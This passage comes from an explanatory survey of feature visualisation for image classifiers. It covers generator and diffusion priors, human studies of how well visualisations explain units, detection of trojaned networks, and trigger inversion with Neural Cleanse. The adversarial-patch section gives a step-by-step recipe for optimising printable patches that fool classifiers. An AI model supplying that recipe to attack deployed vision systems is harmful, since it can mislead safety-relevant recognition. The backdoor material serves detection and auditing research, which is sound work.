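Image quality fell when the network under study had a different architecture from CaffeNet. The images were less clear for GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network, and worse again for a 50-layer ResNet. Part of the reason may be that feeding $G(y)$ into CaffeNet should return roughly the code $y$. When the target is one of CaffeNet's own output units, the search is therefore close to optimising the last few layers directly, which avoids the convolutions where much of the noise originates. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same generator also worked well for a network with CaffeNet's general design but different weights, trained to recognise 205 kinds of places. Nguyen and colleagues suspect the difference in architecture, and add that gradients may travel less well through deeper networks. They did not separate these two causes.

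The generator also drew the faces of people and animals poorly, even for CaffeNet. The settings were chosen by random search for the best-looking images, which makes sense if the goal is a readable picture but doesn't make the picture more accurate.

### Does the image show the network or the generator?

The main objection to this method is that a realistic detail, like the grass around the lawn mower, may come from the generator and not from the classifier. If a generator could draw only faces, for example, every unit would seem to respond to faces. *Feature Visualization* raises this objection to learned priors in general. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) uses a trained generator, StyleGAN2, to study a classifier of celebrity faces, and describes generators as an exception to the usual aim of adding as little bias as possible.

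Nguyen and colleagues tested the objection by training three new networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes. The first 1,000 were the ordinary ImageNet classes, and the other 1,000 contained the same kinds of photographs with an alteration:

- In one network, they cut each photograph into quarters and put these back in random order.
- In another, they swapped the colour channels.
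- In the last, they blurred the photographs.

The original generator, which had learned from normal photographs, then produced visualisations of both groups of output units. Those for altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out details, while those for ordinary classes in the same networks often showed coherent objects with realistic colours and sharp edges.

This is good evidence against the extreme form of the objection. The generator and procedure were the same for both groups, so the difference between the images must come from the classifier. The result also shows that the generator can produce some things that no normal photograph contains. Nguyen and colleagues conclude only that these properties do not come exclusively from the prior.

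The test has limitations, though. The researchers judged the images by eye, knowing which alteration to look for, and did not ask anyone else to identify it blind. Each alteration affected the whole picture and every training image in its class, so it was about as prominent as a feature can be, whereas a planted trigger may cover a small area and appear in a small share of a class's images. The alterations also changed layout, colour and sharpness, but not which objects appeared together, so the test doesn't show whether grass in a visualisation of "lawn mower" would vanish for a classifier that ignores grass. Finding out would require training a classifier on mowers without lawns and checking whether the generator still produced a lawn.

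A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to rare features. For some classes, the method never produced a standard view of the object, such as a whole school bus with its wheels and windows. Only 2% of the school bus photographs in the training set show such a view, compared with 31% for table lamps and 49% for bramblings, two classes whose visualisations usually show the whole object. Nguyen and colleagues took five classes whose visualisations lacked standard views, moved the standard views from the training set into new classes, and trained another network. Visualisations for the new classes then showed standard views. The earlier visualisations therefore lacked them because of what the units had learned, not because the generator couldn't produce them.

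This supports the method, but it's discouraging for anyone looking for a trojan, because a view that made up 2% of a class was not visible in that class's visualisations. A trigger in 2% of the images might still appear, since poisoning creates an unusually strong link between the trigger and the class, whereas a side-on view is one of many ways to recognise a bus, but this can't be relied on.

### Diffusion models as the prior

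Most recent work replaces this kind of generator with a diffusion model, which has usually learned from far more varied images. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) optimises the inputs of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. With a deterministic sampler, the finished image depends only on the starting noise and the encoded text, so the gradient of a neuron's activation can pass back through every denoising step to both inputs. *DiG-IN* visualises four neurons that all respond to some kind of water. Each neuron responded strongly to its own images and only weekly to those made for the other three, so labelling them all "water" would hide how they differ.

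The search needs a good starting prompt, so a vision-language model first lists the objects in the training photographs that activate the neuron most strongly. This step makes the method depend on a dataset again, so an investigator without pictures of forks could not rely on it.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) avoids that dependence and searches for words to put in the image generator's prompt. A language model fills the blanks in a sentence such as "a picture of a ___", Stable Diffusion draws the result, and the classifier scores the image. The gradient passes back through all three models to a set of learned numbers that influence which words the language model chooses. This gradient was too weak on its own, so *DEXTER* adds a second objective that rewards the language model for repeating the words that have worked best so far. The optimisation takes about ten minutes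 per class.

The evaluation used 100 generated images for each of 30 ImageNet classes and measured how often the classifier recognised the class. For the 15 classes with features that belong to the object, the optimised prompts scored 87.9 and the class name alone scored 86.4. For the 15 classes with spurious features, such as a typical background, the scores were 63.0 and 43.1. One would hope for a gain on these classes, but this one is only suggestive because there were just 15 of them and their scores varied widely. Optimisation also corrected prompts that started from deliberately misleading words, such as "lion" for the class "tiger".

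Carnemolla and colleagues also ran a test in which some of the biases were known in advance. They trained classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties, in one case on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older. A language model then wrote a report on each classifier's biases from captions of the synthesised images. People rated the reports about 4 out of 5 on average, but they already knew about the bias in the data, so the ratings don't show that a reader could have discovered it from the report.

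Words can easily describe a hidden trigger such as a fork, but they are a poor fit for features that nobody has a word for. Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER on one such feature inside DINOv3 and reached an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. A plausible explanation is that a search over prompts can't reach an image that no prompt describes, but this was a single feature, and DEXTER's own experiments concentrated on whole classes.

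Researchers have begun to apply the same idea to diffusion models themselves. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises features inside a diffusion model by optimising its latent, starting from an image already steered towards the feature. This makes the search easier, but it also makes it harder to tell what the optimisation has added.

### EnergyDPS step by step

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues proposed a method that needs neither a prompt nor a starting photograph. Its target is $q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$, the distribution from their formula for the trade-off between activation and realism, with $\beta$ again the strength of the pull towards high activation. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet stands in for $p$. The method, EnergyDPS, aims to draw typical samples from $q$, whereas activation maximisation looks for a single best image. It works as follows:

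1. Start with an image $x_N$ of pure noise.
2. At step $i$, use the diffusion model to predict the clean image behind the current noisy one: $\hat{x}_0 = \big(x_i + (1-\bar\alpha_i)\,u_i\big)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}$. Here $u_i$ is the model's estimate of the direction in which noisy images become more probable, and $\bar\alpha_i$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases.
3. Run the vision model on $\hat{x}_0$ and compute the gradient of the activation with respect to $x_i$.
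4. Take the usual denoising step, which combines $x_i$, $\hat{x}_0$ and a little fresh noise.
5. Add the gradient from step 3, multiplied by $\beta$ and a step size.
6. Repeat until no noise is left.

The prediction in step 2 matters because the vision model learned from clean pictures, and its activations on an image that is mostly noise would mean little. Zhou and colleagues also switch off the gradient whenever the activation exceeds a set cap, so the search doesn't push the activation to an extreme. Different starting noise gives different images of the same feature.

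They prove that an ideal version of this procedure samples exactly from $q$. The ideal version needs a correction at every noise level, but nobody can compute that correction, so step 3 uses a gradient as a practical substitute. The proof therefore motivates EnergyDPS but doesn't guarantee that its samples follow $q$.

The main evidence is the rating study of DINOv3 features, in which EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 out of 4, MACO 1.92, and DiffExplainer, an earlier method that optimises the encoding of a prompt, 1.95. Zhou and colleagues had tuned each method to reach a similar activation, and the raters did not know which method had produced the images. All four people preferred EnergyDPS to MACO, but by very different margins. One gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. EnergyDPS also scored highest in ratings from two AI models. It took 96 seconds per image on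 one high-end graphics processor, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer.

Sampling at several activation strengths can also reveal more about a feature than a single extreme image would. For one feature, samples that activated it weakly showed green surfaces with line markings, like a tennis court. Samples that activated it strongly always contained a tennis ball, but in more varied surroundings, so the strongest images alone would not have revealed the court.

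### How far the prior decides the result

None of this removes the prior's influence, but the formula for $q$ at least makes it possible to work out. Suppose both cicadas and forks raise the "cicada" logit, with activations $s_c$ and $s_f$, and that the diffusion model on its own draws them with probabilities $p_c$ and $p_f$. An ideal sampler then produces them in the ratio

$$\frac{\text{forks}}{\text{cicadas}} = \frac{p_f}{p_c}\, e^{\beta (s_f - s_c)}$$

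If forks are a hundred times rarer than cicadas and the activations are equal, there will be one fork for every hundred cicadas. With $\beta = 1$, the fork's activation would have to be 4.6 higher for the two to appear equally often. A strongly planted trigger might raise the activation that much. A trigger that looks like nothing in any photograph would have a far smaller $p_f$ and need a far larger activation advantage. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that matters to the model but looks unnatural.

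In one of their experiments, they generated images for a single feature while also steering the images towards a text description of a great white shark. As they strengthened the steering, the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18, but the content of the images changed drastically. Very different images can therefore activate a feature about equally, so which one appears depends on something else, which was the text in this experiment and is the prior in ordinary use.

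Replacing the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces lowered one automatic measure of image quality from 0.58 to 0.48 but barely changed another, from 6.78 to 6.74. A model that has learned only faces cannot be a suitable prior for most features, so these scores are evidently a weak check on whether an image shows the right thing.

A better check is to hold the prior's contribution fixed and vary only the neuron. Augustin and colleagues do this with "neuron counterfactuals". They start from a real photograph, use Stable Diffusion to produce one version that raises a neuron's activation and another that lowers it, and penalise changes to the main object. For a neuron linked to the class "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand and lowering it removed the sand, while the crab stayed almost the same. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed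 dramatically. A general tendency of the generator to draw crabs on beaches would affect both versions, so it can't easily explain the difference. Other researchers had already marked this neuron as responding to something other than the crab, and the method needs a photograph to start from, so it is better suited to testing a suspicion than to finding a trigger that nobody suspects. Casper and colleagues try the harder task of finding unsuspected triggers with feature-level patches, which also rely on a trained generator.

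## Do feature visualisations explain responses to real photographs?

Even a visualisation made without a generator may reveal little about how a network handles photographs. Gradient ascent usually produces images that activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do, and the network might process these images differently from pictures of real objects. Researchers have tested this by comparing activations inside the network, and by showing people a unit's visualisations and asking them to predict how it will respond to a photograph.

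### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues made the comparison in Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet. They used its output units, which suit the purpose because we know what each one is supposed to detect. If a visualisation of "bullfrog" explains how the network recognises bullfrogs, it should activate roughly the same channels in the earlier layers as photographs of bullfrogs do.

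They compared two images at a given layer with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the layer's activations from weakest to strongest for each image and measures how well the rankings agree. Let $\rho_{\text{same}}$ be the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different classes, and $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ the average between a class's visualisations and its photographs. Their score rescales the last of these:

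$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

If two bullfrog photographs correlate at 0.50, a bullfrog photograph and a pizza photograph at 0.30, and the bullfrog visualisation and bullfrog photographs at 0.32, the score is 0.1, because 0.32 is a tenth of the way from 0.30 to 0.50.

The measured score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, then rose. In those earlier layers, a class's photographs resembled its own visualisation about as little as they resembled photographs of other classes. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same result. The later rise is only weak evidence that the network processes photographs and visualisations alike, because the optimisation forces the final unit to respond strongly, and two images can produce similar activations in a late layer even if earlier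 layers processed them quite differently.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. They accept that a good visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level features such as colour, but the score was also low in middle layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. However, a visualisation would have to match everything that photographs of a class have in common to score 1, including the pond around the bullfrog, so one that correctly left out the pond would score lower. This could explain a score of 0.6, but is unlikely to explain one near 0.

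A visualisation must pass the check to explain how the network handles a class's photographs, but passing isn't enough. An ordinary photograph of a bullfrog passes easily but doesn't show whether the network relies on the frog or the pond. The check is also poorly suited to finding triggers. If forks make a network output "cicada", a correct visualisation of the fork would probably fail, because forks and cicadas activate different channels. Prototype Generation, which appears in the 2024 competition, aims to produce images that activate the network in a natural way.

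### What the extremes of a function can guarantee

Could a better optimiser solve the problem? Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method which only finds a unit's extremes can guarantee an understanding of its other responses. Treat the unit as a function $f$ that takes an image and returns an activation between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation method would return the images with the lowest and highest activations, together with those activations:

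$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max})$$

Let $D$ be any rule that turns these four items into a prediction for every possible image. The simplest rule always predicts the midpoint, $(f_{\min}+f_{\max})/2$, and it is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that no rule can guarantee anything better. For every $D$ and every $f$, there is another function $f'$ with the same four items for which

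$$\sup_x \big|f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big| \;\geq\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

Here is an example with a single input $x$ between 0 and 1. Take

$$f(x) = x^{10}, \qquad g(x) = 1-(1-x)^{10}$$

Both functions have their minimum of 0 at $x=0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x=1$, so a perfect visualisation gives identical results for them. But at $x = 0.5$, $f$ is about 0.001 and $g$ is about 0.999. Any single prediction there must be wrong by at least 0.499 for one of the functions, and a guess of 0.5 is wrong by 0.499 for both. Larger exponents bring this error as close to 0.5 as we like.

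Both functions rise steadily, so knowing that a unit's response only ever increases wouldn't help. Knowing that the function is a neural network, even one trained in the standard way to fit its data, doesn't help either. Once there are two inputs, even knowing that the function is linear isn't enough. The function $wx + (1-w)y$, with $w$ between 0 and 1, always has its minimum of 0 at $(0,0)$ and its maximum of 1 at $(1,1)$, but its value at $(1,0)$ is $w$, which could be anything in between. A second theorem is nearly as discouraging about the easier question of whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum, though a guarantee is possible if we know that the function changes slowly enough.

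This worst-case result proves that a misleading function exists, but it doesn't show that the units of trained networks behave like one. If a visualisation shows an eye, photographs of eyes may well excite the unit too, though nothing guarantees it. Nguyen and colleagues' visualisations of cut-up and blurred classes did show those alterations, so visualisations carry some information about what a network has learned. How much they help explain responses to ordinary photographs is an empirical question.

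Geirhos and colleagues still advise using visualisations to explore, but not to confirm, and always combining them with other evidence such as photographs from the dataset. A visualisation with something like tines in it is a good reason to test whether forks matter, but it doesn't establish that they do. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that whoever controls a model can make its visualisations misleading, so an outside auditor shouldn't rely on them.

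### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how much visualisations help people tell a photograph that excites a channel of Inception-V1 very strongly from one that excites it very weakly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. As references, participants saw either visualisations made with the method of *Feature Visualization* or photographs from ImageNet.

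| Reference images shown | Accuracy with visualisations | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that excite the channel strongly and nine that excite it weakly (first experiment, 10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| The same (second experiment, 23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One that excites it strongly (second experiment) | 65% | 73% |

Without any reference images, people in the first experiment were close to chance, so the visualisations helped. Photographs helped more, and people who saw them answered 3.7 seconds faster on average and were more confident. Experts did no better than lay people. Accuracy was only slightly higher for channels that looked especially easy to interpret than for random ones, and the difference was not significant, so the weak results don't come from an unlucky choice of channels.

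Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage as references, because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain responses to natural images. That seems right for this question, but it matters less to an investigator who has no suitable photographs, who should compare the 82% accuracy achieved with feature visualisations to the near-chance accuracy achieved without any reference images.

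These accuracies are also closer to an upper limit than to typical performance, because the experiment used the most extreme test photographs and gave participants feedback after every answer. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised when people chose correctly. The corn example in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* suggests one reason, which is that people can work out the answer from the weakly exciting references alone. This objection doesn't apply to the last row of the table, where people saw one strongly exciting image and no weakly exciting ones, and visualisations raised accuracy to only 65%.

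### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues argued that optimisation isolates the causes of a response. If so, visualisations should be especially useful for predicting how the response changes when part of a picture disappears. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a main experiment with 250 crowdsourced participants, 50 for each kind of reference image.

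The researchers took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different area. They placed one square where it reduced the unit's activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the unit more. For example, someone who understands that a unit responds to dogs' eyes should pick the copy in which the eyes are visible.

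People who saw visualisations were right about 67% of the time, and those who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time. Photographs, a mixture of photographs and visualisations, and photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important area all gave 66% to 67%. Two crude rules that use no reference images each give 63%. One is to always choose the copy that leaves the main object visible, and the other is to always choose the copy whose square hides the area with less contrast. Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence that visualisations give a better causal understanding than these simpler alternatives.

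However, the task may leave little room for any method to do better than the others. The blurred photographs made the important area almost obvious, yet they helped no more than the other methods. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd. A square of fixed size can also cover several features, or only part of the one that matters. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large causal advantage, but weaker evidence against a small one.

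### More networks and less extreme photographs

Most of the settings for feature visualisation came from work on Inception-V1, so other networks might give different results. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) returned to the task with two different photographs, applied it to nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. They adjusted the number of optimisation steps and the strength of the diversity term for each unit to make the visualisations comparable across networks. They made no visualisations for the two vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, because there was no generally accepted method.

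With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Visualisations were less helpful for every network that had them. They worked significantly better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version, which fits the idea that adversarial noise is part of the problem. Even for the adversarially trained network, though, photographs were far better. Larger networks and larger training sets did not improve the results.

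The most worrying result came from making the task slightly harder. For two of the networks, the test photographs came from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. These photographs still excite the unit more than almost all others do, but accuracy with visualisations fell close to chance. Accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. A visualisation may therefore give some idea of the few pictures that excite a unit most but almost none of the rest of its behaviour, much like the example with $x^{10}$.

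The harder version would be unfair if the top photographs showed cats and those at the 99th percentile showed cars, because nobody could infer one from the other. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against such a sudden change of subject because the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly. That makes a change less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a channel that responds to both cats and cars could produce the same smooth curve.

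Photographs have weaknesses too. Zhou and colleagues point out that choosing pictures above an activation threshold tends to favour those that only just pass it, and that a slightly different threshold can change which pictures appear. In a two-dimensional simulation, they compared a threshold with their own method, which favours high activation gradually, with both methods reaching the same average activation. At the highest level tested, 1.9% of the threshold method's samples lay in a narrow band just above the cut-off, compared with 0.8% for the gradual method. At the lowest level the two were almost equal. The effect in this simulation is modest, and it doesn't change the finding that people learn more from photographs than from activation maximisation.

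### Can visualisations expose an abnormal network?

An auditor may only want to know whether something is wrong with a network, which is a more modest aim than predicting its individual responses. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) trained or collected 24 abnormal versions of ResNet-50, and trained 12 normal ones that differed only in their random seeds. Some of the abnormal networks were plainly worse at classifying ordinary photographs. Others had subtle faults: a trojan, a reliance on class numbers printed in the corner of training images, a class missing from the training data, or training on photographs with blurred faces.

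They tested four saliency methods and one form of feature visualisation, called a caricature. A caricature starts from a photograph $x$ and searches for an image $x'$ that exaggerates what a layer responds to in it:

$$x' = \arg\max_{u}\, \langle f_\ell(u), f_\ell(x) \rangle$$

where $f_\ell$ gives the activations of layer $\ell$ and the angle brackets are a dot product. For each photograph, they divided the average distance between the suspect network's caricature and the normal networks' caricatures by the average distance among the normal ones. A separate network measured these distances. They counted a fault as detected if the suspect's average score over 50 photographs and seven layers was higher than that of every normal network.

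Caricatures detected all the plainly abnormal networks and all six trojans, but only one of the four networks that relied on printed numbers and none of those with a missing class or blurred faces. Denain and Steinhardt designed the test to be easy, so they treat failure as strong evidence against a method and success as weak evidence for it. The trojan result needs particular caution because half of these networks had trojans planted in 30% to 50% of their training data. Detecting all six also required averaging over layers, since no single layer revealed them all.

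Detecting that a network is unusual also does not identify its trigger. In a further test, Denain and Steinhardt supplied 40 ordinary photographs and 40 containing the trigger, and checked whether caricatures of the latter scored as more abnormal. When one photograph of each kind was picked at random, the one with the trigger scored higher between 69% and 93% of the time at the deepest layer tested, depending on the trojan. At most of the other layers, the result was usually close to the 50% expected by chance. The saliency methods reached at least 94%. But every method was given photographs containing the trigger, which an investigator normally lacks, and nobody had to say what a caricature showed. Denain and Steinhardt left visualisations that need no input photograph to future work.

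### Attempts at repair

If visualisations fail because they are too unlike photographs, an obvious remedy is to make them more natural. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, introduced MACO for this purpose. They had found that the usual Fourier method, applied to a vision transformer, produces images with much more high-frequency energy than photographs have. MACO's fixed magnitudes rule this out, leaving only the phases $\varphi$ to optimise:

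$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\, e^{i\varphi}\big), \qquad r = \text{average of } |\mathcal{F}(x')| \text{ over photographs } x'$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform. The choice is based on experiments in which people recognised objects mainly from phase. At each step, MACO also crops the image at random and adds a little noise.

Fel and colleagues scored MACO by how close its images were to photographs of the class, and by whether six other classifiers recognised them. These classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the MACO images made for a ResNet, compared with 20% to 64% for the Fourier method. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops and the noise, the class logit more than doubled, from about 5 to almost 12, but the images moved further from photographs.

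They also repeated the covering experiment with 174 people and three networks. The odds of a correct answer were about twice as high with MACO as with no visualisations when the less important parts of the images were masked, and about 2.5 times as high when they were not. Doubling the odds would raise someone's accuracy from 60% to 75%, for example. The Fourier method brought no significant improvement.

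This is the best evidence that a repair helps people, but the study differed from the original in important ways. All the units were output classes, such as "broccoli" and "cowboy boot", which are easier to recognise than most hidden channels. The researchers also changed where they placed the squares, because people in a pilot study had scored 83% without any visualisations. No group saw photographs as references, so the study can't show whether MACO helps people as much as photographs do.

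VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, goes further and makes an image's activations resemble those of real photographs. For each channel, it sorts the activations from the synthesised image and from the reference photographs, then compares them in order:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_{(i)} - z'_{(i)}\big)^2$$

where $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest activation in the synthesised image and $z'_{(i)}$ the corresponding value from the references. If the image gives 9, 1 and 3 and the references give 2, 4 and 6, the pairs are 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and 9 with 6, so the loss is about 3.7. Position doesn't matter, which leaves the layout free. An image filled with forty eyes, however, produces far more high activations than a photograph with two, and the loss discourages it.

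For hidden units, VITAL first multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response, so background such as the grass behind a beak has little influence.

ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended class, compared with 29% of MACO's. CLIP, which played no part in making the images, recognised 67% of VITAL's images, 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. The figures for MACO are far below the 82% to 97% that Fel and colleagues reported. The two groups used different ResNets and image sizes, so the results of these methods seem to depend heavily on the setup.

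Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to describe the images in their own words, which is closer to the task of finding an unknown feature than choosing between two pictures. They used a language model to measure how similar each description was to the name of the class. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. In another part of the study, people rated how well a hidden unit's visualisation matched the photographs that activate the unit most. That comparison gives VITAL an advantage, because VITAL optimises its images towards photographs of this kind.

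VITAL's good scores for classes have a similar limitation. Its main version uses random photographs of a class as references, and its loss doesn't include the class's logit. We should therefore expect a recognisable cicada whether or not forks also raise the "cicada" logit. Zhou and colleagues group both VITAL and MACO with ordinary activation maximisation, because each still optimises towards a single image. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualisation may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images to reveal a spurious feature, and that their own measures would then score it lower.

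A simpler remedy is to run the search several times and choose among the results. In 2026 experiments on predicted brain activity, Bladon and Bent found that the run with the highest activation was not clearly the one that looked most like a face, and they recommend choosing a representative image by inspection. This works for a brain region already known to respond to faces, but someone inspecting five images for "cicada" doesn't know what to look for and could easily keep the clearest insect and discard the image with the tines.

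## Adversarial patches and trigger inversion

A feature visualisation fills the whole image, so no other content affects the network's response. An adversarial patch covers only a small part of a photograph of something else, and the optimiser adjusts the patch until the classifier's prediction changes. Trigger inversion uses a similar search to find planted trojans, but also minimises the altered area.

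### How to make a patch

The method of Brown and colleagues needs a classifier with fixed weights, a target class and a set of ordinary photographs. The steps are:

1. Start with any patch, such as random pixels.
2. Pick a batch of photographs at random, and for each one a random position, rotation and size for the patch.
3. Rotate and resize the patch, then paste it into the photograph over whatever was there.
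4. Run the classifier on the altered photographs and average the log probability of the target class.
5. Change the patch's pixels by a small gradient step that raises this average.
6. Repeat with new photographs and new random choices.

If $A(p,x,l,t)$ is the photograph $x$ with patch $p$ pasted at location $l$ after transformation $t$, the search solves

$$\max_{p}\; \operatorname{average}_{x,l,t}\Big[\log P_{\text{target}}\big(A(p,x,l,t)\big)\Big]$$

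where $P_{\text{target}}$ is the probability that the classifier gives the target class, and the average runs over the random photographs, locations and transformations. Averaging over photographs rules out patterns that need a particular background, such as one that completes the outline of a nearby object. Averaging over locations rules out patterns that need exact alignment with the network's strides. Averaging over sizes favours coarse patterns, because shrinking a patch blends neighbouring pixels and erases the finest detail. Brown and colleagues mention only shifts, rotations and changes of size, but someone who wants to print the patch could add random changes of colour and brightness in the same way.

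The logarithm also concentrates the search on photographs where the patch still fails. If the patch gives the target a probability of 0.99 in one photograph and 0.01 in another, the gradient with respect to the target's logit is 99 times as large for the second. Without the logarithm, the two gradients would be equal.

In the original 2017 experiments, the target class was "toaster". Brown and colleagues optimised one patch on five ImageNet classifiers together, others on a single classifier, and others on four classifiers for use against the fifth. They tested each patch size on 400 photographs. All these patches were far more effective than a picture of a real toaster of the same size. They also printed a patch and put it on a table beside a banana. One of the classifiers classified the scene as "banana" with 97% confidence without the patch, and as "toaster" with 99% confidence with it.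 The patch had some success against a phone app that they had not optimised it for, but only when it took up much of the picture.

### What a patch shows, and why it is hard to read

Suppose a photograph gives "banana" a logit of 18 and "toaster" a logit of 2. A patch that raises "toaster" to 15 has strongly excited the toaster unit, but the probability of "toaster" is still only about 5%, even if all other classes are negligible. To succeed, the patch has to make the "toaster" logit the larger of the two, by raising it further, lowering "banana", or both. A patch that works across many photographs therefore contains something sufficient, at that size, to change the classifier's decision, but not necessarily something the classifier relies on when it recognises real toasters.

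The backgrounds affect how much of the patch only lowers a competing class's logit. A pattern that suppresses "bee" always helps if every background shows a bee, but if the backgrounds vary, the main competing class changes from one photograph to the next, so suppressing a single class such as "banana" seldom helps. This plausibly explains why the feature-level patches for "fly" looked different on bees and on traffic lights.

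Brown and colleagues attribute the success of their patches to salience. An ImageNet photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so a classifier has to learn which object stands out most, and a patch can stand out more than any real object. They predicted that a network which labels each object separately would label the patch a toaster without changing its labels for the other objects. The poor results with a picture of a real toaster fit this account.

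If the account is right, it makes triggers harder to find. A patch for "cicada" could work by exaggerating an insect's eyes and wings, even if a fork would also make the network classify the image as "cicada".

The patch may also work through a pattern that nobody can name. Brown and colleagues disguised patches by keeping the pixels close to a tie-dye design and cutting the patch into the shape of a peace sign, and these patches kept much of their ability to fool the classifiers. "A tie-dye peace sign" describes such a patch accurately, but it is almost certainly not why the classifier outputs "toaster". The objective does not reward patches for being describable, so later work used a generator to produce them instead of optimising the pixels directly.

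A working patch does not show that anyone has tampered with the network. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, notes that adversarial patches can fool normally trained object detectors more than half the time. To find a trojan, an investigator needs some way to tell its trigger from the patches that exist in any network.

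### Neural Cleanse: looking for a suspiciously small trigger

For each class, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for the smallest change that makes the network assign photographs of anything to that class, then compares the sizes of these changes. Making the network label every photograph "cicada" normally requires changing a lot of pixels, but if the network has a trojan that produces this label, changing the few pixels of the trigger is enough.

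The method optimises a pattern $\Delta$, which holds colours, and a mask $m$, which holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 1 the pattern replaces the photograph, and where it is 0 the photograph stays as it was:

$$A(x,m,\Delta)_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $c$ its colour channel. For a suspected target class $y_t$, the search solves

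$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\big[\ell\big(y_t, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big)\big] + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

where $X$ is a set of clean images, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values. The method adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still change class. Unlike Brown and colleagues' patch, the trigger stays in the same place in every image, which suits a sticker in the corner better than a fork that could lie anywhere.

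The search always returns something, even for a clean network, so the next step is to look for an outlier. If $s_k$ is the mask size for class $k$, its anomaly index is

$$a_k = \frac{|s_k - \operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \cdot \operatorname{median}_j |s_j - \operatorname{median}(s)|}$$

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

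Suppose a network has seven classes, with invented mask sizes. Six of them need masks of size 90, 95, 98, 100, 105 and 110, and "cicada" needs only 20. The median is 98 and the median distance from it is 7, so the denominator is about 10.4. The index for "cicada" is 78 / 10.4, or about 7.5, which is well above 2. If the trigger were larger and "cicada" needed a mask of 80, the index would be only 1.7 and the rule would not flag it.

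Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned networks, and all had an index above 3, while the clean versions stayed below 2. A face recognition network with 1,283 classes also produced 23 false alarms, which isn't surprising because about 2% of the values in a normal distribution fall that far below the median.

The reconstructions varied much more in quality:

| Network and planted trigger | Size of original | Size of reconstruction |
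|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, white square | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs, white square | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces from YouTube, white square | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces of public figures, white square | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, square made by Trojan Attack | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, watermark made by Trojan Attack | 3,598 | 574 |

In the first four networks, the reconstructed trigger was in the right place and looked roughly like the original. The other two had triggers from Trojan Attack, a method that designs a trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons and then retrains the network to respond to it. In these two, the reconstruction was in a different part of the image and looked nothing like the original, but it fooled the network just as reliably. Wang and colleagues suggest that retraining specific neurons makes the network respond to a wide range of patterns, and that their search finds the smallest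 one.

The penalty on mask size contributes to the mismatch. If a third of the trigger is enough to change the network's output, the search can lower the penalty by dropping the rest. That is harmless for detection, but a person might need the missing part to recognise the object.

### TABOR's additional penalties

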